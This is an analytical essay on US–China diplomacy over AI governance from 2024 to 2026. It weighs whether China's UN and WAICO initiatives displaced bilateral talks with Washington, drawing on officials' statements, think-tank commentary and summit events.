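China's contacts with Washington did not become less frequent as its multilateral work grew. In the second half of 2024, China got its capacity-building resolution through the General Assembly and formed the Group of Friends, but it also agreed to a second round of AI talks with Washington and joined Biden in affirming human control of nuclear weapons. China founded WAICO in July 2026, and its Foreign Ministry co-hosted a conference with the UN in Xi'an that August, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026). Chinese officials met American officials a month later. Only 2025, when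 China proposed WAICO and held no AI talks with Washington, fits the view that multilateral work displaced bilateral talks.

In Geneva in 2024, the dispute over chips displaced discussion of AI safety more than the UN did. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). *MAD problem* gives a harsher account, in which the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the controls.

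By September 2026 safety was back on the agenda. According to the Chinese account of the White House meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Some people wanted the talks to move toward development. In *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion* (2024), Gu, a research intern at a think tank, advised both governments to concentrate on what AI could do for education and medicine in poor countries. The September agreement, which covered risks, benefits and incident notices, did not follow that advice.

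The clearest American offers that Beijing turned down concerned nuclear arms. In *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in June that China had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks and had declined to schedule another meeting on arms control. Yet in May it had sent a delegation to Geneva to discuss AI, so it was more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear arms.

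The negotiations over the Lima statement on nuclear weapons are the best evidence against the critics. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that they took more than a year. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow (Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Beijing still agreed to the statement with Washington, though it could easily have left the subject to those bodies, where Russia would have kept resisting it.

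A weaker version of the claim is that Beijing has too few people who understand AI to draft texts for the UN and prepare for talks with Washington at the same time. The overlap among diplomats seems small, because different officials handle the two, but technical experts may be scarcer. Xiao Qian complained that Beijing had published no clear agenda for the new dialogue. This could mean that the effort had gone elsewhere, though a government may also keep its aims quiet before a negotiation.

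### Why the talks stopped for two years

Beijing may have preferred other forums, Washington may have lost interest, or relations may have been too bad for either to act. The relative importance of these explanations changed between May 2024 and May 2026.

| Period | Beijing's choices | Washington's interest | Wider relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | Put chips first in Geneva, then agreed to a second round | High under Biden | Poor: China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan |
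| January 2025 to March 2026 | Proposed WAICO, and agreed in Busan to cooperate on AI | Low under Trump | Tariffs and export controls, then a truce in October 2025 |
| April to May 2026 | Agreed to government talks while preparing WAICO | Rose sharply after Mythos | Better, with a state visit |

Both sides share the blame for the poor start. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a former American official, called the Geneva round "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because each delegation arrived expecting a different agenda. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would have eased its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected that year. Beijing may have seen little reason to hurry back after that.

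Even so, Beijing and Washington agreed to arrange a second round when Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. China had suspended arms control talks over Taiwan a month earlier but was still willing to discuss AI. The second round never took place under Biden, and it is unclear who let it lapse. After the American election in November, either side might have thought it pointless to continue with two months left in his term.

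Sullivan believes Xi and Wang were convinced that the two countries had to cooperate but felt far less urgency than the Americans. He also says they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in *MAD problem* that Chinese officials are wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country because they remember the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. That wariness would slow talks with Washington even if China had no policy on the UN.

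American and Chinese accounts of the Trump period mostly agree. Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem interested. Researchers at Fudan's CGAIG write that after Trump's inauguration the second round "was never placed on the agenda". Sullivan served Trump's predecessor and the researchers work at a Chinese state university, so neither account is neutral. But Aalok Mehta of CSIS said as late as May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among Washington policymakers generally for formal talks with China on governing AI.

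Some of that reluctance was unrelated to Trump. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May 2026, the Republican James Lankford supported them, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal expected China to use them to steal intellectual property.

Bad relations only partly explain the lack of official AI talks between China and the United States. The tariff war made 2025 a difficult year, but Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan that October and agreed to work together on AI. Official AI talks did not follow for almost eleven months. They came after the alarm over Mythos, which led officials from the two countries to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit in May.

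China agreed to talks while it was also speeding up its preparations for WAICO. Its Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May, before the White House formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government that wanted to keep AI safety talks at the UN would have had little reason to publicize the agreement first.

Washington's lack of interest therefore best explains the absence of bilateral AI talks in the sixteen months between Trump's inauguration and the Beijing summit. Beijing's priorities, mainly chips, help explain why the eight months before that produced so little. But Mythos alarmed Beijing as well as Washington, and Sullivan thinks China now feels more urgency. Beijing might have declined an American invitation in early 2025, but Washington apparently did not send one, so there is no way to tell.

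### How Beijing fits the two together

Chinese officials have described the relation between the two routes differently depending on the question and the audience. On 5 June 2026, three weeks after the Beijing summit, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about US–China rivalry in AI and mentioned calls for the two countries to cooperate. According to *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026), she answered that AI "is not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and pointed to China's 2023 initiative, its annual AI conference and its plan for WAICO, but did not mention the dialogue with Washington that the two presidents had just agreed to hold. A critic could fairly cite this answer as evidence that the multilateral route has displaced the bilateral one.

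In July, Wang said WAICO's purposes included supporting the UN's "primary role" on AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). None of the purposes he listed concerned the United States.

The most direct question came on 28 September, three days after the two governments announced their dialogue. A correspondent for the Turkish news agency Anadolu suggested that the dialogue was closer to the American model of governance than to China's. He asked whether China had changed its position and whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not answer either question with a yes or no. He said the UN should be the main channel and that China was "at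 the same time" willing to keep talking to the United States, and he called those talks an "important pathway" toward AI for good.

Guo's wording ranks the UN above the dialogue without making either depend on the other. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he also called the dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship between the two countries. That gives Beijing a second reason to keep the dialogue, unrelated to who should write the world's rules. It also means that the dialogue could end if the relationship worsened, while the UN work would continue.

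Wang went further on 23 October, when he told two American visitors, the former banker John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mao's answer in June. China usually says that all countries should make such rules together, but its foreign minister was proposing that two of them start the discussion. He did not propose that the two countries decide the rules, however, and he may have been flattering his guests. A month later, China's ambassador to the UN again urged the Security Council to support the UN as the main channel.

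### A summit year

China founded WAICO and held AI talks with Washington within about nine weeks of each other, so it can evidently do both in one year. But 2026 was unusual because Trump and Xi had planned four meetings, and presidents like to have something to announce when they meet. The September AI talks also took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so officials could use meetings they were already holding.

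Trump does not seem to have entered the September summit seeking a safety agreement. Hours before he met Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Two days earlier, Stan reports, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Trump therefore treats talks with Beijing as a substitute for the UN, while Beijing presents them as an addition to it. The dialogue can survive that disagreement as long as neither side asks the other to resolve it.

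Beijing can also easily pursue both routes while they require so little of it. It can tell Washington about an accident and still train officials from Laos. The routes could conflict if Washington asked Beijing to stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models, since Beijing has promised developing countries open access to AI. Beijing would then have to disappoint either Washington or those countries, and its choice would be better evidence of its priorities than the events of 2026 are.

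WAICO may also have made the talks harder indirectly. Xiao notes that some people in Washington saw its launch as China's response to Pax Silica, and that this strengthened the impression of a contest between rival institutions. Multilateral work could thus damage bilateral trust even without diverting diplomats from the talks. The effect cannot have been very strong, since the talks went ahead two months later.

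Some of the people involved see no contradiction between the two routes. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who puts the UN first, told an audience at the US Capitol in late April 2026 that China and the United States had a "mutual interest" in AI safety. Singer, who wants the bilateral talks to focus on extreme risks, thinks other countries will eventually have to take part because some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, must be worldwide.

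### Complaints about a two-power deal

Bilateral talks could also displace the UN route if Beijing and Washington settle matters that other governments want to discuss there. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that on 16 September, days before the two countries' talks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the world's AI competitors to work together and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

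Delegates from other countries seem to want US–China talks but don't want to be left out of them. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, spent two days at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026. He repeatedly heard that any US–China conversation had to be part of a global one, and he heard a good deal of anxiety about where relations between the two countries were heading. Countries with fewer resources felt they were "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI". Some delegates wanted an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Edelman doubted that such a body could keep up with the technology and expected the US–China talks to stay at the forefront.

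Four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a special summit on AI safety closed in Barbados. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The participants also supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, so their demands covered safety as well as development. Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not mention the US–China dialogue, but a Chinese state agency would be unlikely to report complaints about talks that Beijing had just joined.

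None of these people objected to the dialogue itself. Other governments may have objected in private or in their own newspapers. They also have little to object to yet, because Beijing and Washington have not agreed on any rule that applies to anyone else.

The overlap is growing, however. The day after the Barbados summit, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Bessent wants to discuss similar subjects with Beijing. In Barbados, Guterres had also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other. Under the incident channel, a Chinese warning would go only to Washington. If Brazil or Kenya used the same faulty model, it might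 not be told unless the two governments agreed to share the part of the warning that others needed.

### What could decide the question

Chinese and American officials have held only two known rounds of AI talks. Between those rounds, the American president changed, a tariff war began and China started work on WAICO, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. China's UN work does not rule out talks with Washington, since China did both in 2024 and again in 2026. But the talks might have gone deeper if Beijing had cared less about the UN.

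Government records probably contain some of the missing evidence. Messages sent after the August 2024 meeting would show whether either government proposed a date for the second round and how the other replied. The instructions to the Chinese delegation in Geneva would show whether it had orders to steer discussion of safety toward the UN or only to bring up chips. Members of the public can request Biden's presidential records starting in January 2030, though the government may withhold classified ones for longer. China is unlikely to publish its own records.

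Future behaviour may answer the question sooner. A year with fewer summits would show whether the experts keep meeting when neither president needs something to announce. A new crisis over Taiwan would be another test. In 2022, China ended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. If Beijing cancelled the AI dialogue for the same reason, the cause would be its relationship with Washington rather than a preference for the UN.

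The UN Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Beijing could first agree with Washington on a definition of an AI incident, then ask other governments at the meeting to improve it. Or it could tell Washington beforehand that the definition must wait for the meeting, which would give the critics an example of the kind of refusal they have so far been unable to cite.
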